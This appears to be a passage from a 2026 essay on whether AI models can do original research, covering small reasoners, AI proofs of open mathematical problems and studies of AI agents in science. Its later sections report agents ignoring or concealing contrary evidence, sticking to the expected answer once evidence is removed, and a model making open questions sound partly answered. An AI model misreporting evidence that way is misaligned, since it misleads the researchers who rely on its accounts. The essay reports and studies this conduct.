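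A simpler option is to keep the facts outside the model. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model with 7.4 billion parameters that combines reasoning with web searches to make up for its limited capacity. The model scored 75% on AIME 2026 and 63% on WebWalkerQA, which requires navigating websites to find answers. This is the most practical form of the cognitive core, though the model still needs enough knowledge to choose what to search for.

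### Getting more from less text

Small models have fewer parameters but do not necessarily train on less data, so they do little to explain why people need so few examples. Other researchers have tried training models on less text.

One approach begins training with data that contains no facts. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), a team at MIT generated patterns on a grid in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. Every sequence follows a different hidden rule, so a model can predict the next state only by working out the rule from the earlier states. The team trained a model on 164 million tokens of these patterns, then on ordinary text. It learned up to 1.6 times faster and became as much as 6% better at predicting text. Starting with 1.6 billion tokens of web text, about ten times as much data, helped less.

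This is some of the best evidence that part of what models learn in pretraining does not depend on knowledge. The grids contain no facts about the world, so the benefit must come from practice at finding rules or from some other general habit of processing sequences. But the saving is small compared with the gap between people and models, which is at least 50,000-fold.

Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, creates extra training text from existing documents. The method finds pairs of related documents and trains a model to write one from the other. That model then writes new documents, which are added to the originals for training. It learns only from the original collection, not from a larger teacher model. In tests with models of 3 and 6 billion parameters, the method gave up to 60% of the improvement that came from having 20 times as much original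 text, compared with a baseline model trained repeatedly on the same limited text.

The method is similar to reading two articles, noticing what they have in common, and writing a third. Neither experiment used an amount of text close to what a person encounters in childhood, and both measured general ability rather than the ability to do research.

### Models that know only old text

Another way to limit a model's knowledge is to train it only on text from before a certain date. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This would test Patel's question more directly than any competition, because general relativity was a real discovery and the model couldn't have read about it.

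In 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich announced Ranke-4B, a family of language models with 4 billion parameters, 80 billion tokens of training text and several cutoff dates for that text, the earliest in 1913. In 2026, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Given a few Python programs in its prompt, talkie could write some very simple new ones, mostly by making small changes to the examples. It must have learned to do this from the prompt, since there were no programming languages in 1930.

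That is far from rediscovering a theory, and a failure to rediscover one would be hard to interpret. These models are small by current standards, and the old text contains few of the long worked solutions that modern models are trained on. The models were trained on hundreds of times as much language as Einstein had seen, but they have had none of the later training that made Limite good at mathematics. Adding that training would be awkward because modern solutions would introduce modern ideas.

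A success would also have to be interpreted with care. Old books often have later introductions, and libraries sometimes record the wrong date, so a few pages written after the cutoff can end up in the training data. The person asking also knows the answer and can give part of it away in the prompt. For example, a prompt that asks whether someone in a falling lift would feel their own weight already contains one of Einstein's main ideas.

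### Research questions

Only one test of the small models, ArXivMath, is based on research. Its problems come from recent mathematics papers and have answers that a program can check. Limite beat Google's Gemma 4, which has 31 billion parameters, on all six competition tests that Prignano and colleagues ran, but on ArXivMath it scored 25% to Gemma 4's 36%. VibeThinker-3B, which began with much broader pretraining, scored 30%. A public leaderboard lists GLM 5.2 at 57%, but Prignano and colleagues found the leaderboard's grading program unreliable on this test.

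After its training with VibeThinker, Limite was trained further by solving competition problems. This raised its score on the Apex Shortlist, which consists of other competition problems, from 25% to 51%, but raised its score on ArXivMath, which tests research problems, only from 20% to 25%.

Missing knowledge is the most likely explanation, because a research problem often depends on definitions and theorems that no school competition uses. Prignano and colleagues say that the model may struggle with knowledge of the mathematical literature. But the later training consisted largely of short-answer problems, so the model may have learned a way of solving problems that suits contests. Giving it the relevant definitions and theorems in the prompt would help separate the two explanations.

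By December 2026, no small general-purpose reasoner seems to have solved a well-known open problem. Prignano and colleagues suggest that a larger system could send questions to many copies of Limite at once and combine the promising answers, but they report no trial of this. The larger system would choose the questions and supply the knowledge of the field.

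## What AI solutions to open mathematical problems show

The third of the argument's four steps is that models fall short of researchers. This claim is easiest to check in mathematics, because a proof is either right or wrong. AI systems solved hundreds of open problems in 2026. How these results affect the argument depends on how often the systems failed and where their ideas came from.

### How often models succeed

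Listing only a model's successes makes it look better than it is. Terence Tao, of the University of California, Los Angeles, made this point early in 2026 in Patel's interview *Terence Tao*. By then AI tools had helped solve about 50 of some 1,100 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But when researchers ran models on large numbers of these problems, the success rate on any given problem was only 1 or 2%.

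Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes two attempts by Google DeepMind teams that fit that estimate. In January, one team used Gemini to go through 700 Erdős problems and solved 4. In May, another team's system solved 9 of 353, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

Mathematicians set up First Proof to compare AI with experts more fairly. They contribute problems that they have solved but never published, so a model can't have seen the answers. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) reports that 30 mathematicians met at Harvard in June 2026 to grade the second batch. Seven of the ten problems were solved by at least one of four AI systems, so each system alone may have solved fewer. Some of the solutions were flawless, some needed small revisions and some were wrong.

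In October, OpenAI released a much larger set of solutions, to 372 problems out of about 4,000. According to Leech and colleagues, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs, and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

| Attempt (2026) | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
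|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January | 700 Erdős problems | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May | 353 Erdős problems | 9 | 2.5% |
| First Proof, June (four systems combined) | 10 unpublished problems | 7 | 70% |
| OpenAI, October, in full | about 4,000 open problems | about 234 | 6% |
| OpenAI, October, in full or in part | about 4,000 open problems | 372 | 9% |

The percentages don't measure progress, because the problems differ so much. Many Erdős problems are obscure, while the October list included some of the most famous questions in mathematics. Nine per cent of that list is far more than any mathematician has solved. First Proof gives the most direct comparison with experts, but it is a demanding one because the human score is 100% by design. Each problem came from someone who had already solved it in their own speciality.

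The October results were also cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of computation on ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues convert very roughly to $100 to $1,000. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*).

In an independent count, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

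The most famous of them was the Riemann hypothesis. It concerns the same zeros of the zeta function that made Ramanujan's formulas for the primes wrong. The real parts of the important zeros lie between 0 and 1, and Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that they are all exactly ½. If he was right, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released the proof on 20 November. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers confirmed it within a day. Dozens of people ran the code without errors. Two separate tools showed that the final theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis that number theorists had already written in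 Lean's shared library, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. A week before the release, forecasters had expected a solution in about 2035.

### Where the ideas came from

#### Forgotten answers

Some of the first successes were rediscoveries. On 25 December 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Erdős problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. A few hours later, someone pointed out that Erdős himself had published an answer in 1977. The DeepMind team that solved four problems in January also found solutions to nine others in the existing literature.

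Finding a forgotten paper is useful, and a model's broad knowledge gives it a large advantage in doing so. But a rediscovery doesn't have to come from memory, as Ramanujan's many rediscoveries show, and nobody can tell whether GPT-5.2 recalled any of the 1977 paper.

Barreto and Price also noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer. They got further by making a problem sound easier than it was. The model had the same knowledge and ability either way, so some of its failures must have had another cause, perhaps stopping too soon.

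#### The unit distance problem

If you place n points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A square grid gives many such pairs if you choose the spacing carefully. With a spacing of one-fifth of a unit, a point in the middle has 12 others at distance 1. Four are in its row or column, and the other eight are three grid steps away in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². A large grid with this spacing has almost six such pairs per point.

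Other spacings do even better, but in 1946 Erdős conjectured that there was a limit of about

n^(1 + C/log log n)

where C is a constant. The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Most mathematicians believed him.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had found arrangements that beat this limit. The model used algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers, such as the one you get by including the square root of 2. Nobody had successfully applied it to this problem before. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted the paper to a leading journal.

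Breadth of knowledge probably mattered a great deal here. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) argues that an expert in algebraic number theory who had looked for a counterexample would probably have found one, but that no such expert had a reason to look. The result is very close to what Patel had asked for when he wondered why models never connect two things they have learned. In the 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*, Patel accepted it as an example and admitted he was now "totally moving the goalpost".

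But reading alone can't have produced the counterexample. The model had to carry out a construction that Jacob Tsimerman, another leading number theorist, called "intimidating". It also had to pursue a possibility that would have seemed hopeless based on most of what it had read.

#### A proof of less than a page

Mathematicians did not lack relevant knowledge when they worked on problem 1196, which asks how large, in a particular sense, a primitive set can be. A primitive set is a collection of whole numbers in which none divides another, such as 2, 5, 9 and 21. Price, who had dropped out of college, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of the problem. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that the model's argument took less than a page, after mathematicians had worked on the question for 60 years. The model used a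 different starting point instead of Erdős's framing, from which all those mathematicians had begun.

Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, describes the main idea as a random process that runs from the bottom up. Roughly, the process starts with a small number and repeatedly multiplies it by a randomly chosen factor. Each number it reaches divides all the later ones, so it can land on at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities of landing on each member therefore add up to at most 1, which limits how big the set can be. The proof also uses the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool for studying primes.

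According to Sanderson, a specialist who heard this idea would know how to complete the proof. So the specialists had the knowledge they needed but hadn't thought to use it that way. This case is the hardest of all to explain by the model's wider reading. Luck may have played a part, though, because hobbyists and companies were trying models on hundreds of problems at the time, and some of those attempts were likely to produce a good idea.

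#### The Unique Games Conjecture

The Unique Games Conjecture is about puzzles made of variables and links. Each link joins two variables and has a rule that matches each value of one with a value of the other. If some assignment of values satisfies every rule, it is easy to find, because you can guess the value of one variable and follow the links to all the rest. The conjecture is that no efficient method can tell a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can hold at once from one in which barely 1% can, unless there are efficient methods for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard.

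Proving this requires a way to turn a problem already known to be hard into a puzzle of this kind. OpenAI's October release included a proof. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. She was well placed to recognise a borrowed idea, but this was one expert's judgement in the week the proof appeared.

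#### A strip without zeros

Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros of the zeta function only in a thin, narrowing band at the edge of the region where they might lie. OpenAI's model wrote a 199-page proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Because the zeros are arranged symmetrically, none has a real part between 0 and 1/8 either, so the proof ruled out zeros in a quarter of the region.

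The result limits the error in the usual estimate of the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). If x is 10^24, there are about 1.8 × 10^22 such primes, and the error is at most around 10^21. The Riemann hypothesis, if true, would reduce that limit to around 10^12.

The mathematician Frank Calegari called the strip a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved" without the full hypothesis. Yet its ideas seem much less new than the theorem. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible, although it also proves a new sieve, a tool for isolating primes by removing other numbers. A great result can come without a great new idea, from seeing that two familiar methods would work together and getting every detail right for 199 pages.

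#### The Riemann proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also built on an older argument. Mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis in a simpler setting, where polynomials replace whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, uses the fact that a polynomial can have the same root several times. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, but if each occurs ten times, there can be only ten different ones. Stepanov built polynomials with many repeated roots to put an upper bound on the number of solutions to an equation.

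Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's explanation of how he and Claude got around this. Alpöge had noticed two quite different ideas in a simplified problem, one of them very recent, and found the right setting to combine them. He and Claude then looked at chains of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each link in the chain imitated one repetition of a root. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, and the answer astonished Alpöge, who wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end.

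So a person chose the direction and a model did much of the hardest work. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a list of open problems for testing AI, counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from the AI. It did not count one solution whose authors said they could not clearly separate their own reasoning from the model's. The Riemann proof might not pass that test either. Most of the October results probably would, since people contributed little beyond the problem and the prompt.

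### Known techniques and counterexamples

Sceptics had accepted many of these achievements but doubted their originality. Early in 2026, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt said in an interview with Epoch AI that the open problems AI had solved were about as hard as the easy or medium questions in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. He said that in his own field, algebraic geometry, models mostly searched the literature for the answer and went perhaps one or two steps further. He thought a graduate student with the same knowledge would "do a lot more reasoning".

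That is the four-step argument applied to a single subject. Litt said he was going by impressions, and his comparison would be hard to test because no graduate student knows as much as a model. He also suggested that models might not have learned the techniques that a student with the same knowledge would have picked up. The gap would then be one of procedural knowledge rather than a missing capacity.

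By July the claim was more modest. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) said that AI had made highly significant contributions to mathematics, but that even the best of them had only applied known techniques. In August, Schneier on Security divided the results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. It said no AI had yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem, but its guess was that one would do so "sooner rather than later".

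The part about counterexamples is no longer accurate. Only 78 of the 372 problems in the October release, or 21%, were solved with counterexamples. djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The description did fit the summer's biggest results, the unit distance problem and the Jacobian conjecture, a question in algebra that Alpöge settled with a counterexample in July. A counterexample can be easier for a machine, because it can search through many candidates and check each one.

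Doubts about models' ability in particular fields have also become harder to defend. Litt had found models weak in number theory, but their most famous success then came in that field. Xiaolei Wu, who works on group theory, wrote that the October release covered "almost all the major open problems in my field".

Nobody has a clear test for what counts as a new technique, so it is harder to tell whether the solutions use only known ones. The Unique Games proof is the best evidence that they don't. Another October result concerns whether an algorithm can decide, for any polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. The usual approach was to extend that proof to fractions using a formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions, but nobody could find a formula of the required kind.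 The model got past this obstacle with a proof that doesn't use such a formula.

Early in the year, Tao had found that models lacked this ability. He said that in papers for the top journals, existing methods typically deal with about 80% of a problem and mathematicians have to invent something for the rest. He found models good at trying all the standard methods, often with fewer mistakes than people, but when those methods left a gap, the models' suggestions wasted more of his time than they saved.

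Tao's description also implies that most of the work in a good human paper is applying known techniques. Litt went further and said that a new technique might be a hundred old things put together. If so, there is no sharp line between new techniques and known ones, and the sceptics' description of AI results would also fit many human results.

In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer responds to the October release by repeating the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they keep reusing. One of his is to replace a manifold (a space that looks ordinary at close range) with an object from ergodic theory (the study of how systems behave on average over a long time). He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended it in another. He then found the trick and both papers in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that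 "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned.

The technique was known, but only to a few people, and none of them had seen that it would solve those problems. Choosing it was the same kind of achievement as Sauer's, since he had been proud of using it in unexpected places.

By his account, the trick appears in only two specialist papers, so a model may not retain it. This one may have remembered it anyway, perhaps because a striking method is easier to retain than an arbitrary fact, or it may have looked the papers up. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so in most cases outsiders can't tell whether the model remembered a method or looked it up.

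### Whether knowledge or reasoning did the work

The results refute the claim that models can't solve mathematical problems at an expert level. They also refute the stronger claim that models only repeat what they have stored, because stored answers can't explain the First Proof solutions or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The third step of the argument is therefore false in mathematics, at least for solving problems, because models no longer have a shortfall there that a missing capacity could explain.

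These solutions don't show that models reason as well as mathematicians do. A model that knows every field could solve a problem with fairly ordinary reasoning if it knew the one technique that makes the problem easy. A mathematician who didn't know the technique would need to reason much better to solve it. The systems that solved these problems have both broad knowledge and some ability to reason, so we can't tell from their successes how much each contributed. The cases also differ, since broad knowledge explains a lot about the unit distance problem but little about problem 1196.

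By early 2025, language models had been trained on most published mathematics but had solved almost no open problems. The literature grew little over the next 18 months, yet the models' results improved enormously. Broad training was therefore not enough by itself, and most of the improvement must have come from better use of what the models had learned. Some could still have come from greater knowledge, because companies don't publish the size of their models, and newer ones may be larger and retain more from specialist papers.

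Effort may be a third ingredient. Leech and colleagues estimate that an average October result took between 1 million and 20 million tokens. A person would take about three weeks to 15 months to hear and read that much language, while the model took hours. Litt thinks time may be the key to new ideas. He rarely has a brilliant idea that solves a problem at once, and typically has to spend months with the problem first. A model that can do months of thinking in an afternoon might solve problems that an equally good but slower reasoner would not have time to solve.

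To separate these explanations, someone would have to vary one and hold the others fixed. For example, a company could train a model without the papers on a particular technique and test whether it still solved the problems previously solved with that technique.

### Solving problems and forming concepts

Even before the October results, some mathematicians had said that solving problems is only part of their work. Sanderson cites a saying that good mathematicians prove theorems, great ones come up with conjectures and the greatest come up with definitions. David Bessis, a former research mathematician, writes in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) that the theorem he ranks second among all his results takes only a few pages to prove once one has the right preliminaries. Counting only the proof would leave out the thinking that went into those preliminaries.

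Sanderson's main example is the idea of a group, which mathematicians now use to describe symmetry of every kind. It began with a search for a formula to solve equations of the fifth degree, like the one for quadratic equations that people learn at school. In the eighteenth century, Joseph-Louis Lagrange studied what happens to an expression when you rearrange its letters. There are 24 ways to rearrange the letters in

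(a + b)(c + d)

but they produce only three different values. Lagrange saw that this is why one can reduce an equation of the fourth degree to one of the third. To do the same for the fifth degree, he would have needed an expression in five letters that takes only three or four values, and there isn't one.

Some fifty years later, Niels Henrik Abel solved the problem by proving that no general formula exists. Évariste Galois, working at about the same time, realised that mathematicians should study the symmetries themselves. His papers were unclear and reviewers rejected them. Joseph Liouville saw their value about twenty years after Galois's death, and Camille Jordan turned them into something like modern group theory another twenty or so years later. In the twentieth century, physicists used groups to predict the existence of quarks.

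A system rewarded for solving problems would have learned to produce work like Abel's. Nobody at the time could have scored Galois's idea, since it didn't solve the famous problem any better than Abel's proof had. Tao makes a similar point about physics. Copernicus's Sun-centred theory at first predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the old one. Whether an idea is fruitful depends on what others later do with it, so Tao doubts that developers can train models to have fruitful ideas the way they train them on problems with checkable answers.

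In May 2026, François Charton, whose small networks had found a counterexample in 2024, told Physics World that building theories was "completely out of reach right now" and would probably remain so for some time. The OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck also thought that models did not understand why a problem was worth solving and had no broader programme of their own.

Tao's second distinction was between jumping and climbing. He compared models to machines that can jump higher than any person but either reach the top of a wall or fall back down. A person climbs to a ledge, helps others up to it and starts again from there. This part of the contrast has since weakened, because AI results now build on one another. The proof about equations in fractions depends on two other new results from the same release, and four more papers in that release cite the result on the strip without zeros. Alpöge's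 timeline for the Riemann proof begins with an AI result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, so he and Claude built on another company's result within six weeks. The models still don't carry experience from one problem to the next in their parameters.

The distinction between problems and concepts has lasted better, though it is less sharp than it sounds. Sanderson described three ways an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis: it might find a connection between two fields, build a new theory that made the answer clear, or simply work harder and produce thousands of pages that taught nobody anything. He thought only building a new theory would require a kind of intelligence that models had not yet shown.

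The actual proof has something of the first, since it started from a combination of two ideas, and a great deal of the third, since Alpöge estimates that a readable version would exceed 250,000 pages. It might also contain the second. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, points out that no person has read the 17 million lines, and that they almost certainly contain new connections or even new techniques. A proof of that length must also contain a great many definitions. Lean can confirm that they are consistent with the rest of the proof, but it can't identify which of them deserve a name and a field of study of their own.

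One test of a new concept is whether other people use it, and mathematicians have only begun to build on AI results. Within weeks of the unit distance result, four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another old conjecture of Erdős's, about sums and products of real numbers. Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 October solutions could do many new things with them. So far, mathematicians have borrowed only methods from the models. The oldest of these proofs is less than a year old, though, and it took decades for group theory to be recognised as important.

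## Evidence from experimental science and AI research

Success in mathematics may not carry over to other kinds of research. A program can check a formal proof, so a company can train a model on huge numbers of attempts and easily discard the failures. A biologist may need months in the laboratory to test one hypothesis, and the result may still be ambiguous. Outside mathematics, a researcher also has to choose which ideas are worth that much effort, and give up an idea when the results go against it.

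### Hypotheses from models, rated by scientists

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge models' ideas about puzzles from the scientists' own papers. The researchers collected 121,640 preprints (papers that authors post online themselves) in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. They left out the main archive for mathematics and computing, partly because models' training data usually include its papers.

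A model extracted each paper's central puzzle, background and hypotheses. The team discarded cases in which the puzzle revealed the hypothesis, then gave the remaining puzzles and their background to 26 models, all released in 2025 or earlier. Seven were reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Every model had to propose as many hypotheses as the paper did.

Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 provided 25,139 usable sets of ratings. Each received five hypotheses about their own paper, at least two from each type of model, and rated them from 1 to 9 on four scales:

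- novelty, or how much the hypothesis added to the puzzle and background
- feasibility, or how far one could design a concrete experiment to test it
- probability, or how likely it was to be true
- willingness to pursue it in a future paper

Average ratings were near the middle of the scale in every field and lowest in the social sciences. When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point higher than another for probability, their willingness to pursue it was about 0.31 points higher. For novelty, the difference was only 0.12 points. Nobody tested the hypotheses, and the ratings can't show whether the models' ideas were as good as people's, because the scientists knew the ideas came from AI and did not rate human ideas alongside them.

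Models without reasoning training tended to propose the same hypotheses as one another, while the reasoning models' hypotheses were about as varied as the authors' own. Model size alone didn't explain the difference. This suggests that reasoning training helps a model use more of what it knows, though the two groups also differed in other ways.

#### The shortage of null hypotheses

In the study, a null hypothesis predicts that an expected effect is absent, for example that a drug does not slow a tumour. The authors had proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often, so the gap is at most 0.8 percentage points. In 90.6% of the papers whose authors did propose a null hypothesis, none of the models did. Web search and longer extracts from the papers did not close the gap.

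Some authors may have had early results, unavailable to the models, that suggested there was no effect. Bao and colleagues also suggest that training on the literature biased the models towards predicting effects, because scientists seldom publish experiments that found none.

If that is the reason, the models lack a kind of knowledge more than the ability to reason. It is easy to turn "A affects B" into "A does not affect B", but hard to know when the absence of an effect would be surprising enough to be worth testing. Newcomers to a field often can't tell either.

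#### Telling good ideas from bad ones

Bao and colleagues also had three models rate the hypotheses. The models' scores clustered in the upper middle of the scale, and their correlation with the scientists' scores never exceeded 0.35. Two of the models rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67, compared with 4.36 for the authors' hypotheses.

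A model with 14 billion parameters did better after training on the scientists' ratings. Given two hypotheses in biology, 69% of the time it picked the one that the scientist had found more novel, compared with 50% for guessing. So a model can learn part of what people call scientific taste, but this one needed thousands of expert ratings.

Poor selection may also explain why models did badly in *Reconstruction* (2026). Chen, Fei and colleagues gave seven leading models a paper's reference list, but not the paper, and asked for the paper's main idea. On 643 papers in six fields, the models succeeded between 3.4% and 15.0% of the time. When models reviewed one another's proposals and a tournament chose the winners, the average success rate rose to 36%, and it was still 31% for papers that appeared after the models' training data ended. It seems the models had often produced the right idea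 without recognising it as the best.

Several models also produce more candidates than one, which may explain some of the gain. A low score isn't necessarily a failure, because one set of references could lead to many good papers. Another model judged whether each proposal matched the real idea, and Bao and colleagues' results are a reason to be wary of such judges. But their judges did better when comparing two ideas than when scoring each one separately, so a tournament may be a sensible way to use them.

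A model may also recognise an open question without telling the user. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 40 questions from newly accepted papers. When asked whether each question had been studied, it correctly classed 98% as unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers said so plainly. The others tended to make the question sound partly answered. When Zyskind built the answer from the model's separate judgements, the share that said so plainly rose to 95%. This is another case of a model not using knowledge it has. Among the 22 models he compared, the gap between recognising that a question was open and saying so was larger in the more capable ones.

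### Knowledge questions and chemistry projects

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the models that best answer questions about a field also do best on projects in it, as they should if research depends mainly on knowing the field. It used 1,125 questions and eight projects in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Experts divided the projects into common research tasks, such as predicting the product of a reaction, and collected questions about each task. In the projects, a model proposed a solution, a program scored it, and the model used the score to try again.

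Models that scored well on questions usually also did well on related projects. GPT-5, for example, was good at algebra questions and at finding equations that fitted data. Two exceptions were in chemistry.

In one project, language models searched 1.37 million compounds, each built around a metal atom, for the one with the highest polarisability, which is how easily an electric field shifts a molecule's electrons. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all found it within 100 suggestions, while 100 random guesses would have about one chance in 13,700 of including it. Yet none of these models did well on questions about the properties of such compounds, such as the charge on the metal atom and how readily the compound gains an electron.

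Song and colleagues conclude that a model can make discoveries without knowing exactly how a compound's structure determines its properties, and that a sense of which direction to search in matters more. The evidence for this is weak, because only 18 questions were about these compounds, and most of those concerned other properties. The models may also have had the small amount of knowledge that the search required. Larger molecules are generally easier to polarise, so a model that knew this and got a score after each round could have made quick progress.

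The other exception, in the opposite direction, was planning how to make a molecule. Chemists do this by working backwards from the molecule, one reaction at a time, until they reach ingredients they can buy. GPT-5 answered 85% of the questions about this correctly. But when the models had to plan whole routes, they often proposed impossible molecules or reactions, and they did no better than older specialised programs.

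Small errors would add up, as in the Tower of Hanoi. If each step were 85% accurate, only 44% of five-step routes would be free of mistakes. But that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o did best of the language models on this project, even though it was older than GPT-5 and had no reasoning training. GPT-5 more often used invalid notation for molecules inside a route, although it handled the same notation well elsewhere.

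Another comparison in the study bears more directly on the four-step argument. DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 began as the same pretrained model, so they should have stored much the same facts, but R1 reasons at length before it answers. R1 scored higher than V3.1 in all four sciences. One task was to judge whether a compound could work as a pill by applying a well-known guideline that sets limits on properties such as the molecule's weight. V3.1 got 65% of these questions right and R1 got all of them. Both models presumably remembered the guideline, but R1 was better at applying it.

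Longer reasoning helped only up to a point. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from medium to high increased its chemistry score from 53% to 60% but hardly changed its scores in the other three sciences. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. The projects were easier than laboratory work in one important way, because a computer could score each suggestion, whereas a chemist who had to make 100 metal compounds might need years.

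### Models that ignore evidence

Laboratory results seldom come as a single score, so scientists have to interpret them. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) examined how AI agents do this in problems such as identifying the chemicals in an unknown solution. According to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the researchers gave three language models two kinds of software for running experiments and labelled every step of 619 attempts. The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of attempts and made a claim without evidence in 53%. They successfully changed their answer in response to contrary evidence only 26% of the time, but were almost perfect on tasks that only required setting up a procedure.

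The study didn't include reasoning models. People also cling to favourite hypotheses, so without scientists' scores on the same problems it is hard to say how bad 26% is. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, doubts that reasoning models really reason, partly because models trained on nonsensical steps can still reach correct answers. But if the steps a model writes are a poor guide to how it reached its answer, it may also have used a piece of evidence without mentioning it.

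Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the evidence and seeing whether the answer changes. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) did this with data about cells and genes. After harmless changes, such as renaming the genes, the agents gave the same answer 98% of the time, as often as when they repeated the unchanged task. But when the researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer, agents running on Claude still got 77% of the benchmark's credit. These agents noticed that the evidence was missing but mostly answered as before. They often kept their answers even when the researchers reversed the evidence.

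This is some of the best evidence in experimental science that knowledge can make it hard to notice a failure to reason from data. The agents presumably knew from the literature what such data usually show. A biologist might also trust the literature over one data set, but should report that the data no longer supported the conclusion.

The Claude results come from only 22 tasks, each repeated three times. The agents could also spot the missing evidence, which suggests that they were able to follow the evidence. An agent gains nothing by admitting doubt when a benchmark rewards only the expected answer, so training on such tests could teach it to ignore what it has noticed.

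### AI systems doing AI research

AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and laboratory science. A program can measure how well a new model performs, but large experiments are expensive, so someone has to choose which ones to run.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Rates also varied by type of task, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

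A company's task log has an advantage over a benchmark because it covers work that researchers needed done, much of which depends on private code that no model could have seen on the internet. But researchers choose which tasks to hand over to the agents, and their choices can change the average success rate. Suppose a log contained only monitoring tasks, with a success rate fixed at 79%, and serving tasks, with a rate fixed at 25%. If the share of monitoring tasks rose from 20% to 60%, overall success would rise from 36% to 57% even though the agents had not improved. Researchers might instead hand over harder tasks as they came to trust the agents, which would hide real improvement.

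The times are also estimates, and finishing a task unaided doesn't guarantee the result was useful. Most importantly, someone had already decided each task was worth doing. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's own view that people remain central to developing AI.

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, has tried to measure judgement too. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's best-known measure, which rates models by how long people take to do the same tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models are still improving exponentially at some tasks but are weaker where judgement matters. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered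 none of the tests useful.

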